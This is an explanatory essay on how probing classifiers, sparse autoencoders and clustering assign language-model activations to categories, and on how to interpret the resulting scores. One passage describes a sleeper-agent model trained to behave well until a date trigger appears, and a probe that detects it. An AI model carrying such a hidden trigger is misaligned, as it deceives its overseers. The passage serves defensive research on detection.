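# Evaluating claims that probes and classifiers identify categories in language model activations

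## How tokens and activations are assigned to categories

A probe, or probing classifier, is a small classifier that predicts some property of a text from the numbers a language model computes while processing it. Researchers train only the probe and leave the model unchanged. They use probes to test whether a model's internal states contain information about properties such as a word's part of speech, the sentiment of a sentence or the kind of reasoning step under way, and they usually report the answer as an accuracy figure. According to Belinkov's *Probing Classifiers* (2021), the method probably began in 2015, when two groups trained classifiers on word embeddings, the fixed vectors that represented words in earlier systems. Researchers have since applied it to much larger models and to categories with practical stakes, such as whether a prompt asks for help with a weapon.

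An accuracy figure measures how often a classifier's outputs match the labels that a person, a rule or another model recorded for the same examples. What the figure means depends on how both the outputs and the labels were produced, and understanding that requires some knowledge of what happens inside the model.

### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model works on tokens: whole words, pieces of longer words, punctuation marks. A program called a tokenizer cuts the text into them, and the model turns each one into a vector, a list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, every layer adds two things to it. The attention step brings in information from other positions in the text, and a small network called an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms each position by itself. Barez, Wu and colleagues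 (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, write the step from one layer to the next as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h_\ell$ is the vector after layer $\ell$, and $h'_\ell$ is the halfway result, after attention and before the MLP. The formula leaves out a rescaling step. Researchers call the running sum the residual stream.

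An activation is the vector that the model computes at one layer for one token position. In Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, a passage of 100 tokens gives 100 vectors at every layer, each with 4,096 numbers. By the middle layers, attention has mixed in information from the preceding text. As a result, the word "so" has a different vector after an equation than after a question. Probes can therefore recover properties of the context, but their success is hard to interpret because a classifier may draw on the token itself, its neighbours, its position or the topic.

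An activation is assigned to a category only when someone labels the text and applies that label to the activation the text produced. The 4,096 numbers for "walk" do not include an entry marked "verb". Belinkov describes the setup formally. The original model $f$ maps an input $x$ to an output, and $f_\ell(x)$ is its representation of $x$ at layer $\ell$. The probe $g$ maps $f_\ell(x)$ to a property $z$. The pairs of $x$ and $z$ form a probing dataset, which is separate from the model's training data. The reported performance therefore depends on the probe and the probing dataset as well as on the model and its training data, so it is a mistake to credit or blame the model alone.

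### From a text to a score

Researchers who probe a model must decide what to label. The unit can be a single token, a span of a few dozen tokens, a sentence or a whole prompt. In some studies, researchers instead label a component inside the model and then apply that label to every token that activates it. Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026), in *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*, classify tokens by part of speech, but part-of-speech tags apply to words, and a tokenizer may split one word into several tokens. They match words to tokens by character position and keep the activation of each word's leftmost token, reasoning that averaging over the tokens could dilute the signal.

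A unit longer than one token has many activations and one label, so the researcher must pool: reduce the many vectors to one vector or one score. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, compare three ways of doing this in a filter that looks for prompts about biological weapons. One takes the mean over all $T$ tokens:

$$\bar{h} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} h_t$$

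Another method appends a question to the prompt, asking whether the text contains harmful biological information, and keeps only the activation at the last token. In the third, the probe gives each token its own score $s_t$, smooths the scores with a moving average, $m_t = 0.5\,s_t + 0.5\,m_{t-1}$, and takes the highest value of that average. The mean probe does badly on long prompts, where the dangerous part may be a small fraction of the text and the rest outweighs it. In their tests, the mean probe performed worse than the smallest separate classifier, while the moving-average probe performed between the second- and third-smallest. Both probes are trained the same way, and the difference comes entirely from how they combine tokens at the end, so "the accuracy of a linear probe" is not well defined unless the pooling method is specified.

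Researchers also have to choose which layer's activations to use. Bondielli and colleagues use one late layer, while other studies fit a separate probe at every layer and plot the results. If a paper reports only the best layer's score, that score will tend to be slightly too high unless the researchers chose the layer using separate data.

Next comes the fit. The commonest probe is logistic regression, which gives each number in the activation $h$ a weight, adds up the result and squeezes it into a probability:

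$$p(y=1 \mid h) = \sigma(w^\top h + b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w^\top h + b)}}$$

Training picks the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ that make the recorded labels $y$ (1 for the category, 0 for everything else) as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the cross-entropy loss

$$-\sum_i \big[\, y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i) \,\big]$$

With many categories, researchers can train a separate classifier to distinguish each one from all the rest. They usually penalize large weights, because a classifier with thousands of weights can otherwise fit a few hundred examples by chance.

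The main alternative needs no optimisation. Average the activations of the positive examples, average those of the negative ones, and subtract:

$$u = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{i \in P} h_i \;-\; \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{i \in N} h_i, \qquad s(h) = h^\top u$$

The vector $u$ is the mean-difference direction, and a new activation scores high if it points the same way. Unlike logistic regression, the mean difference cannot give less weight to a coordinate that varies a lot for unrelated reasons, but it has nothing to tune and works with very few examples.

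Either method produces a number, and someone has to set the threshold that turns it into a category. The default threshold is a probability of 0.5, which is often wrong for a safety filter because even a small share of false alarms blocks many harmless prompts. Cunningham and colleagues therefore study their probes at false-positive rates between 0.1% and 10%. Moving the threshold can change an activation's category even when the model and the probe stay the same.

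Each of these choices requires data, so researchers usually divide the labelled examples into a training set to fit the weights, a validation set to choose settings such as the layer and the penalty, and a test set used only for the final score. Many studies use only two sets. Where data are scarce, researchers use cross-validation, in which they split the data into, say, five parts, train on four, score on the fifth, and repeat until each part has been used for scoring. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) divides its data more strictly. It uses 32,000 prompts about subject-verb agreement, built from ten sentence templates, with separate templates and words for calibration, feature selection, validation, testing and a final confirmation step. A random split would have put near-copies of the same sentence in different sets.

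### Where the category comes from

The most familiar way to assign tokens or activations to categories is to train a supervised probe, a classifier fitted to the activations from labelled text. The labels can come from quite different sources. Bondielli and colleagues take theirs from a treebank, a corpus in which annotators have recorded the grammar of every sentence. Their treebank has 252,284 tokens tagged with 17 parts of speech, and the tags follow a published scheme developed independently of language models.

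*Beyond Tokens in Language Models* (Benito-Rodriguez, Nasufi and colleagues, 2025) used labels from a language model. Mistral-7B-Instruct wrote texts in answer to 669 prompts, and GPT-4 Turbo split them into chunks and assigned each chunk to one of five classes (instructional, explanatory, speech, narrative or code). Human reviewers then removed the chunks with wrong labels. Probes on the averaged activations of Mistral-7B reached an F1 score (explained below) of 0.98. On an existing corpus of web texts, whose many fine categories were merged into eight, the best probe reached 0.71. The paper attributes the gap to the larger number of classes and the similarity between them. That is plausible, but the labelling also differed, because GPT-4 Turbo drew the chunk boundaries to fit the categories and reviewers removed the failures, while each page in the web corpus has a single label, whatever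 it contains.

Researchers can also assign labels before the text is written. The training set of Cunningham and colleagues consists of about 70,000 prompts, half of them attempts to get information about bioweapons and half harmless. Claude models wrote all of them, following a document that specifies permitted and restricted content. Each prompt's label comes from the instruction used to generate it, and nobody read the prompts afterwards to decide which were harmful. This method is cheap and scales well, but some labels may be wrong because a model does not always write what it was asked to write.

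The second route builds a direction from contrasting prompts, usually with the mean-difference formula. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues on a "sleeper agent", a model deliberately trained to behave well until a trigger appears, such as a statement that the year is 2024. The experimenters built a detector from pairs of prompts that ask the assistant whether it is doing something dangerous, with one version ending in "yes" and the other in "no". The difference between the mean activations gave a direction, and projections onto it separated triggered from untriggered inputs with an AUROC above 0.99, where 0.5 is chance. The experimenters set the labels by writing "yes" or "no", and none of the prompts used to fit the direction contained the trigger or the bad behaviour. MacDiarmid and colleagues suggest that triggered and untriggered activations lie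 so far apart that many directions would separate them. If so, the detector works, but it is still largely a guess that its direction represents danger or the model's knowledge that it is misbehaving. Refusal directions are built the same way, except that the model's own behaviour determines the labels, with prompts it refuses in one group and prompts it answers in the other.

A third route starts with no labels at all. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that learns to rebuild activations from a long list of building blocks while using only a few of them at a time. In the basic version it computes

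$$z = \sigma(W_{\mathrm{in}} h + b_{\mathrm{in}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\mathrm{out}}\, z$$

where $\sigma$ now stands for a function that sets most entries of $z$ to zero. Training minimises $\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$: the error of the reconstruction plus a charge for every active entry. The entries of $z$ are the features, or latents. The SAE in the part-of-speech study turns 4,096 numbers into 131,072 features, and its probes took those features as input in place of the raw activations.

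Training gives a feature an index but no name. To name it, researchers gather the texts on which it is most active and look for what they share, usually with the help of a language model. In *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), for example, gpt-4o-mini writes a short explanation from the contexts with the highest activation, then uses it to predict how active the feature will be on held-out contexts. People then commonly describe any token on which the feature is active as an instance of the named category. But the name is based on the strongest examples, and the procedure does not guarantee that the weaker ones, which may be far more numerous, resemble them. A familiar category also may not have its own feature. Bondielli and colleagues could recover parts of speech from SAE features very well but found no one-to-one match between the two. Compact groups of features represented each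 part of speech, and related parts of speech shared some features.

The last method is to cluster the activations first and name the clusters afterwards. K-means, the standard algorithm, places a chosen number of centres among the activations, assigns each activation to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its members, and repeats the last two steps. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) uses it to sort the sentences of agents' reasoning into twelve clusters, which it numbers but does not name. Unnamed clusters can still be informative. Cluster 10, for example, accounts for 14.0 percent of the sentences at which an agent commits to an action and 5.9 percent of sentences at matching positions elsewhere in the same decisions.

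In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) name the categories they find. They average the activations within each sentence of a model's reasoning and train a very small SAE on the averages, with between 5 and 50 features, so that it behaves like a clustering method. For each cluster, they give a language model the 100 sentences that activate the feature most and 100 random members, and it generates a title and a description. For one of their models, 14 of the 15 categories matched a label that a human had written. They also retrained that model's SAE five times from different random starts and found that on average 93.3 percent of its features reappeared. This is good evidence that the grouping is stable, but it doesn't show whether the titles are right. Venhoff and colleagues say that their naming step brings in no assumptions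 about which mechanisms should exist, since the SAE finds the categories, but the prompt assumes that each cluster has a cognitive function, because it asks what cognitive function the sentences serve. A cluster that held together because its sentences were short, or full of digits, would quite likely still get a cognitive function as its title.

A simple way to check a category's name is to read a random sample of its members. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) groups tokens in context by susceptibility, which is not an activation, but the naming problem is the same. For each of twelve clusters, the paper prints 30 random members and marks whether each one fits the cluster's theme. In seven clusters more than 90 percent fit, and only one cluster fell below 75 percent. The misfits in a cluster named "months and seasons" included years and the word "date", which shows that the name was a bit too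 narrow.

### What the scores measure

Accuracy is the share of examples on which the classifier's output equals the recorded label. Belinkov imagines a probe that scores 87.8 and asks whether that is high or low. Answering requires at least a comparison with the majority baseline, the accuracy of a rule that always answers with the most frequent label. If 90 percent of the examples belonged to one class, the probe would score below this baseline. In the chunk dataset of Benito-Rodriguez and colleagues, 1,159 of the 3,238 chunks in the table of categories are instructional, so a rule that always answers "instructional" is right 36 percent of the time without any access to activations.

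Precision and recall measure different kinds of error. Precision is the share of flagged examples that have the label, and recall is the share of examples with the label that the classifier flags. F1 combines precision ($P$) and recall ($R$) as $2PR/(P+R)$, which is high only if both are high. A "macro" score averages the scores for each category equally, so a rare category counts as much as a common one.

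Unlike these measures, AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. It is also unaffected by how rare the positives are, which can be a strength or a serious weakness. For example, a filter that catches 90 percent of harmful prompts and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless ones looks excellent on a balanced test. But if only 10 prompts in 10,000 are harmful, it correctly flags 9 and wrongly flags about 100, while its AUROC stays the same. For this reason, Cunningham and colleagues use a version of AUROC that gives extra weight to low false-positive rates instead of relying on the ordinary one.

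The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) summarises precision across all levels of recall. Its chance level equals the share of positives in the test set, which is 0.5 if the set is balanced and 0.125 if one example in eight is positive. An AUPRC of 0.5 is therefore no better than chance in the first case but may be quite good in the second.

The remaining measure, kappa, applies to the labels. Two people who label the same examples will agree on some of them by luck, and kappa subtracts the luck:

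$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected from how often each labeller uses each label. If two labellers each call 90 percent of examples "safe" at random, they will agree on about 82 percent of them, so an observed agreement of 90 percent gives a kappa of only 0.44. Cohen's kappa is for two labellers, and Fleiss' kappa extends it to more. Neither measures whether the labels are correct, since two labellers with the same wrong idea of the category would reach a kappa of 1.

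### Eight reasoning operations, from text to score

*Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (Jeong, Hwang and colleagues, September 2026) examines whether a model's activations differ according to the kind of reasoning step it is writing. The researchers gave mathematics and theorem problems to three open models, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma4-31B. They kept the written solutions whose answers a fourth model, Qwen3.6-27B, judged to be right.

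The categories come from George Pólya's *How to Solve It*, a 1945 book on mathematical problem-solving. Jeong and colleagues turned its four stages into 28 operations and kept eight that occur often:

- extraction (restating what the problem gives)
- direct mapping (turning words into symbols)
- decomposition
- recall of a formula or rule
- deduction
- algebraic manipulation
- arithmetic computation
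- final answer

GPT-5 labelled the spans. It received the problem and the full solution with every word numbered, together with definitions and worked examples, and returned the first word, last word and operation for each span it found. It was instructed to tag only key content and to leave a passage untagged when unsure, so the labelled spans are the ones it found reasonably clear, and the probe never has to classify the less clear text between them. The instructions also forbid overlapping spans, although the first worked example tags the 5 in a sum of 2 and 3 both as the end of the arithmetic and as the final answer.

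To check GPT-5's labels, seven annotators, including three of the paper's authors, labeled 84 spans, with three annotators per span. All three agreed on 50 spans and at least two agreed on 81, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.666. GPT-5's label matched the human majority on 64 of the 84 spans (76.2 percent), with a Cohen's kappa of 0.715. The annotators saw each span already highlighted in its context, so the check tested GPT-5's choice of operation but not whether it had drawn the span boundaries sensibly.

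The activations then go through several steps. Spans of more than 300 tokens drop out. From any span longer than 50 tokens, Jeong and colleagues keep a 50-token window around the token at which the model was least certain what to write. They pool the window by taking either its middle token or the mean, and scale each vector to length one. Principal component analysis (PCA) reduces the vector to 128 numbers by keeping the directions along which the training activations vary most, without regard to labels. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) does use the labels. It looks for directions along which the class means lie far apart compared with the spread inside each class, and for eight classes it finds at most seven. Call the resulting seven numbers $z$. For each operation $c$ the study takes the difference between the mean of its training spans and the mean of all the others, and scores a new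 span $i$ by its projection:

$$d_c = \frac{\mu_c - \mu_{\neg c}}{\lVert \mu_c - \mu_{\neg c} \rVert_2}, \qquad a(i,c) = z_i^\top d_c$$

This is again the mean-difference direction, but in a space that LDA has partly shaped using the labels. That shaping has little effect on the ranking. With mean pooling and no LDA, Qwen3-8B still reaches a macro AUROC of 0.938.

Each operation contributes at most 300 spans to the training set and 60 to the test set. For Qwen3-8B, 14 of the 608 questions occur in both sets. Jeong and colleagues also fit the same labels with two baselines that don't use activations. One is a logistic regression on the words in the span, using the better of two ways of counting them, and the other uses only the span's relative position in the solution. Each cell below gives the macro AUROC and then the macro AUPRC, for which chance is about 0.13.

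| Model | Activations | Text only | Position only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.937 / 0.742 | 0.849 / 0.549 | 0.718 / 0.279 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.895 / 0.646 | 0.854 / 0.562 | 0.708 / 0.269 |
| Gemma4-31B | 0.899 / 0.641 | 0.802 / 0.466 | 0.751 / 0.311 |

The 0.937 means that a randomly drawn span with a given label scores higher than a randomly drawn span without it about 94 percent of the time, on average over the eight operations. It is not the share of spans that the probe labels correctly. It is also for mean-pooled spans, whereas the paper's main figures use the middle token. The appendix lists mean-pooling scores by operation, averaged over layers 10 to 30, and for Qwen3-8B these average 0.966 rather than 0.937, presumably because the two averages cover different layers.

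Comparing the scores within a row is more informative. Position alone gives an AUROC well above 0.5, because solutions tend to open with extraction and close with a final answer. A text classifier using word counts from the span reaches 0.849. Its gain over chance is about four fifths of the probe's, and for decomposition, which has stock phrases, it slightly beats the probe on AUPRC. The remaining gap is real and appears in all three models, but its meaning is less clear because the two classifiers use different information. The text classifier receives only the words inside the span, while the activations also reflect the problem and all the earlier text. GPT-5 had access to the whole solution when it chose the labels. A text classifier with the same context might close some of the gap, but the paper does not report one.

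Jeong and colleagues also run three other tests of whether vocabulary explains the probe's results. For each test span, they find one span with similar words but a different label and another with different words but the same label, then check which has a probe score closer to the original's. The median favours the shared label for all eight operations, but the confidence intervals for recall, algebraic manipulation and arithmetic computation include zero. The second test uses spans that contain words typical of a competing operation, and the probe for Qwen3-8B still reaches an AUROC of 0.919. The third keeps only spans in which digits and mathematical symbols make up between half and three quarters of the tokens. The overall AUROC is 0.917, but on just 49 spans, and arithmetic computation has an AUPRC of 0.510 against a chance level of 0.204. Together, these results make it hard to maintain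 that the probe only detects cue words, but vocabulary may still account for a fair part of its performance, especially on the three operations whose confidence intervals include zero.

To test whether position explains the probe's performance, the study sorts test spans into five bins by where they start in the solution and scores the unchanged probe within each bin. AUROC stays between 0.916 and 0.973. Position cannot explain much of this performance, because spans in the same bin start at roughly the same point. However, four of the five bins had enough examples for only five of the eight operations.

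As a check, the whole pipeline was also run on passages from the first Harry Potter novel, which GPT-5 labelled with five discourse functions, such as question and speculation. The best layer reached an AUROC of 0.665, so the procedure does not produce a high score for every set of GPT-5 labels. The comparison supports little beyond that, because a novel and a page of algebra differ in so many ways.

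Jeong and colleagues also tested where the activations get their information by stopping the first token of a span from attending to the 30 tokens before it. This lowered the score for the span's own operation on average, so the activation at the start of a step draws on what came just before. The masking does not test whether the model goes on to use the category.

Every number in the table measures agreement with GPT-5's labels. The paper uses the 84 human-labeled spans to check GPT-5's annotation and reports no probe score against them. On 20 of those spans, GPT-5's label did not match a human majority (three of the 20 had no majority). Random mistakes by GPT-5 would lower the probe's score of 0.937, so the probe would be better than it looks. Mistakes that follow a pattern in the text could raise the score. If GPT-5 tended to label any sentence that begins with "therefore" a final answer,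 a probe could learn the same pattern and score higher for repeating the mistake. The 84 spans are too few to show which kind of mistake GPT-5 makes. Jeong and colleagues call the annotations "approximate labels of textually expressed reasoning functions" and caution against taking them as ground truth about what goes on inside the model.

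## Four views of what an accurate probe shows

Researchers disagree about how to interpret a probe score like the 0.937 that Jeong and colleagues report. Some think it shows that the activations contain the information in a form that a simple classifier can use. Others give it little weight until they know what the probe could have scored without the trained model. A third group holds that a model represents a category only if it uses the category. People who build safety monitors mostly want to know whether the probe will be accurate where they deploy it. Many researchers switch between these views depending on the project, but each view calls for different experiments.

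### Belinkov's framework

Belinkov's framework separates a probe's score, which depends on the model, the probe and the data used for each, from the conclusion a researcher draws from it. Belinkov found that researchers interpreted scores in several ways, often without defining their terms. They took good scores as evidence that a representation was of high quality, that the information in it was readable or extractable, or even that the model relied on that information. They took bad scores as evidence that the probed property was absent, or present but unusable.

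If a probe scores higher on one model than on another, and the two models were trained on different text, the difference may come entirely from the text rather than from the models' design. Belinkov recommends comparing a probe's score with an upper bound, or skyline, as well as a baseline, because a baseline alone does not show whether the score is high. The skyline can be human performance or the score of a model trained to predict the property directly from the text. If the skyline is 89, a score of 87.8 suggests that the probe extracts nearly everything there is to extract when the baseline is 60, but it means very little when the baseline is 86.

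Probe accuracy is least informative about how the model performs its own task, because the score doesn't depend on the model's outputs. A probe could detect a property accurately even if that property had no effect on the model's next-word predictions. Belinkov concludes that absolute claims about the quality of a representation are hard to support. Relative claims about how easily a classifier can extract a property can be supported with good controls, but claims that the model uses the property need experiments that change the activations.

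### The decodability view: the information is there and easy to reach

Alain and Bengio (2016) made the classic case for reading probes at face value in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They fitted a linear classifier at every layer of image networks and compared these probes to thermometers that measure the temperature at many places at once.

Their argument starts from a puzzle in information theory. The mutual information $I(X;Y)$ measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If $Z$ is computed from $Y$ alone, and $Y$ from $X$, then

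$$I(X;Z) \le I(X;Y)$$

The data-processing inequality implies that later layers of a network cannot contain more information about the input than earlier ones. Yet Alain and Bengio's probes were more accurate at deeper layers. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, probe error fell from 99 percent on the raw input to 31 percent at the last layer they probed.

A neural network rearranges the information in its input instead of adding to it. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a photograph of a lion next to the same file printed as rows of hexadecimal digits. The digits contain at least as much information as the picture, but only the picture lets a person recognize the lion quickly. A linear probe measures how much of the information a very simple classifier can use. The method therefore requires simple probes, because a more complex probe would no longer measure how accessible the information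 is.

Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) refine this idea in *Use and usability*, a review of how several disciplines talk about representation. They distinguish whether an internal state carries information, whether that information is useful for the system's goals, whether its format is usable, and whether the system uses it. A state can meet some of these conditions without meeting the others. Signals leaving the retina carry useful information about an object's identity, but the brain must process them further before a simple decoder could read it. A rat in a maze may have easily decodable information about the texture of the walls that doesn't help it find the food. Linear probing tests whether the format is usable, and it tests usefulness only to the extent that the researcher has chosen a property that matters for the system's goals.

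*What do you learn from context?* (Tenney, Xia and colleagues, 2019) introduced edge probing, the best-known work in this tradition on language models. It turned eight standard labelling tasks into questions about one or two spans of a sentence. For example, given the spans "eat" and "strawberry ice cream", the probe must predict that the second is the thing eaten. The probe gets only the vectors inside the spans. If the right answer depends on the rest of the sentence, the probe can use that information only if the model has already moved it into those vectors. This is a strong argument, and it doesn't require the probe to be linear. Tenney and colleagues used a small two-layer network. Like other good work in this tradition, theirs didn't rely on raw accuracy alone. They compared their results with those from vectors that ignore context and from a model whose upper layers had random weights.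 They concluded that the models encoded syntax well but improved only a little on context-free vectors for tasks about meaning.

An accurate probe supports a narrower claim than it first appears to. John Hewitt's blog post *Designing and Interpreting Probes* contrasts the hypothesis people want to test with the one they actually test. They want to know whether a model has developed a notion of some property and encodes it to do its job better. They test whether a particular family of classifiers, trained in a particular way on a particular dataset, can predict the property on held-out examples better from the model's activations than from a baseline representation. Each of these qualifications matters, but abstracts that describe a model as "encoding" something usually omit most of them.

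On the decodability view, a probe fails if it does no better than the baseline on unseen examples. Alain and Bengio also rule out probes with so many inputs that they could fit random labels, since their measurements would then be "entirely meaningless". A failed probe is weaker evidence than a successful one because, as Baker and colleagues point out, the experiment tests two hypotheses together, one about which information is present and one about its format. A linear probe may fail even though the information is present in another form.

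### The baseline view: subtract what the probe could do unaided

Hewitt's post also makes a good argument that a probe's high accuracy does not by itself show what the language model has learned. Training a neural network to recognise objects in a camera's photographs does not show that the camera has learned to recognise them. A language model's activations may be like the photographs. If they preserve the whole sentence, a powerful enough probe with enough training data can learn from them anything it could have learned from the sentence. High accuracy would then be guaranteed, whatever the model had learned.

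Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, therefore asked whether an accurate probe has found structure in the representation or has just learned the task. Hewitt's post replaces the thermometer with a craftsperson, whose results depend on skill as well as on materials. To measure the skill, Hewitt and Liang give every word in the vocabulary a random label and keep it fixed, so that "walk" might be class 17 wherever it occurs. No language model can have learned these labels, so a probe can predict them only by recognising the word and memorising its class. They then subtract:

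$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

In their part-of-speech experiments, a linear probe and a nonlinear probe differed by at most 0.1 points in accuracy but by more than 20 points in selectivity.

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) scores a probe by the length of the shortest message that would convey a dataset's labels to someone who already has the activations. If the property is easy to extract from the activations, the message needs only a simple rule and a few corrections. If it is hard to extract, the message is longer because it must describe a more complicated rule. The score therefore combines accuracy with complexity, and two probes with the same accuracy can have very different message lengths.

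Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, objected to the whole idea of holding the probe back. If the aim is to measure how much information the representation $R$ has about a property $T$, then the quantity to estimate is their mutual information, and any probe $q$ gives a lower bound on it:

$$I(T;R) \ge H(T) - H_q(T \mid R)$$

Here $H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the label before anyone looks at the activation, and $H_q(T \mid R)$ is the probe's average loss. A better probe has a lower loss and so gives a tighter bound. On this view, researchers should use the best probe they can build, however complex, and Hewitt and Liang present a false choice between finding structure and learning the task.

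The mathematics is right, but Pimentel and colleagues themselves show that it has an awkward consequence. BERT, the language model they study, almost certainly gives different vectors to different sentences, so in principle someone could recover the sentence from its vectors. The vectors therefore contain exactly as much information about parts of speech as the sentence does. By this definition, every model that loses no information about the sentence encodes the same amount, and no experiment is needed to measure it. Pimentel and colleagues infer that probing may not be well grounded, and they call for a formal account of how easy information is to extract. This is roughly the point of Alain and Bengio's lion example. I think the objection works against a loose use of the word "information" but doesn't undermine the case for simple probes.

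In practice the two sides are closer than this suggests. Pimentel and colleagues also subtract a baseline. They remove part of the information from the activation, for instance everything except the word's identity, and measure how much worse the probe does. Belinkov cites later work in which Zhu and Rudzicz found this criterion almost equivalent to selectivity, in theory and in experiments.

A control has to test for the specific shortcut a probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether copying an activation from a model's written reasoning into another run will succeed. Early positions succeed more often than late ones, so a probe could score well by detecting an activation's position in the reasoning. One of the study's controls gives each position a random label, and another shuffles the real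 labels among activations at the same position. A control that gives each word a random label would not detect this shortcut.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) extends the argument from probes to every method of explaining a network. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and found "significant" brain activity, because the standard analysis ran many tests without correcting for their number. The paper calls an analysis a dead salmon if it still returns an explanation when researchers run it on a system known to lack the relevant mechanism. The usual test case is a network with random weights, and probes often do well on one.

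The paper's remedy is to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers must specify which questions about the network they want to answer (a distribution $\mu$), which explanations they will consider (a set $\mathcal{E}$) and how they will measure error ($D$). The best explanation $e$ is the one with the lowest expected error,

$$L_\mu(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mu}\big[\, D(q(\mathfrak{C}),\, S_e(q)) \,\big]$$

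where $q(\mathfrak{C})$ is the true answer to question $q$ about the network and $S_e(q)$ is the answer that the explanation gives. In ordinary probing, the questions concern only observed activations, the candidates are linear classifiers and the error is the classification loss. An accuracy figure is then an estimate from a finite sample, and it needs an error bar and a comparison with a null model. The paper distinguishes four ways in which such an estimate can go wrong.

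Estimation error is a familiar problem. It occurs when a result would change with another random seed, dataset or setting, or when researchers try many layers and report the best result without correcting for the number they tried.

Misspecification means that even the best probe of the chosen type fits badly. Suppose a layer has one direction for whether the subject is plural and another for whether the verb is plural. The subject and verb agree when both are plural or both are singular. No linear probe can separate these cases from the rest, although the layer contains the information needed to do so.

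Non-identifiability means that several incompatible explanations fit equally well. The paper's example is a tiny network that copies its input $X$ into two nodes, $A$ and $B$, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. An explanation that uses only $A$ predicts every output correctly, and so does one that uses only $B$. The two are equally simple, so preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help. Setting each node by hand can test them. If $X = 1$ and $A$ is forced to 0, the output is still 1, but the explanation with only $A$ predicts 0. Similarly, two probe directions can classify a test set equally well but classify new text differently, and more examples of the same kind as those in the test set may never distinguish them.

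The last failure is measuring something other than what is claimed, for example when researchers measure linear decodability and report that the network computes the concept. Error bars can't fix this, because a measurement can be accurate without supporting the claim.

On the baseline view, a probe fails if a control task, a text classifier or a random network accounts for its score. Such a failure does not show that the trained layers lack the information. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that a random network does almost as well as a trained one on parts of speech, but much of that information was already in the words, and the comparison measures only what training added.

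### The use view: a category the model ignores is not represented

A model's activations can contain information that the model does not use. Barez and colleagues give leftovers from earlier processing as one example. In a study that Belinkov recounts, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2021) built training sets in which a property had the same value in every example, so learning it would not help a model with its task. Probes could still predict the property from the model's activations. Elazar and colleagues (2021) erased a property from the activations and checked whether the model got worse at predicting words. Erasing properties that probes predicted accurately did not reliably cause a large drop in performance.

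Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, gives the philosophical case for caring about this. Suppose BERT wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that it took "waltzes" for a verb. That is an explanation of the model's behaviour, and it can be true only if there is a fact about what the model took the word to be. Harding proposes three criteria for such a fact:

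- Information: the activations bear information about the property.
- Use: the system uses that information to perform its task.
- Misrepresentation: an activation can, at least in principle, get the property wrong.

A probe that succeeds on unseen data establishes only the first of the three criteria. To test for use, Harding proposes reducing the information in an activation while leaving everything else in it unchanged. If the model then does worse, it was using the information. Because nobody knows how the later layers read the information, Harding treats probes as stand-ins for those layers and requires that the change make every plausible and successful probe less certain. Plausible probes might be linear, for example, and no larger than necessary, though Harding leaves the full list of conditions open.

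The misrepresentation criterion responds to what Jerry Fodor called the disjunction problem. Baker and colleagues illustrate it with a brain area that responds to faces and also to electrical outlets that look like faces. If correlation is the only standard, the area detects "face or outlet" and never makes a mistake. Saying that it mistakes outlets for faces requires a reason to think its function is to detect faces. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that part of that reason comes from the downstream systems that use the state. The same problem arises for probes. A direction labelled "deception" might respond to both deception and fiction, and only its effect on the rest of the model could show that responding to fiction was an error.

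*Representation in large language models* (2025) requires use but not misrepresentation, arguing that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing by themselves and so don't belong in a test for representation. It also objects that Harding's criteria tie representation to a single task, which makes claims about representation less general. Harding offers the three criteria as building blocks, not as strict conditions.

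On the use view, a category fails if removing it leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. This test can mislead. In the network with nodes $A$ and $B$, removing $A$ changes nothing because $B$ takes over. Even when removing a category does change behaviour, what to call the category can still be unclear. Biologists have known for decades that part of a frog's brain responds to small moving dark spots and controls how the frog catches prey, but they still debate exactly what it represents, as Baker and colleagues note.

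### The monitoring view: it only has to be right in deployment

Someone who runs a filter for bioweapons prompts, like the one Cunningham and colleagues built, only needs a probe that catches dangerous prompts, rarely flags harmless ones and takes very little compute to run. Such a probe is good enough even if it works by recognising vocabulary or relies on information that the model itself doesn't use.

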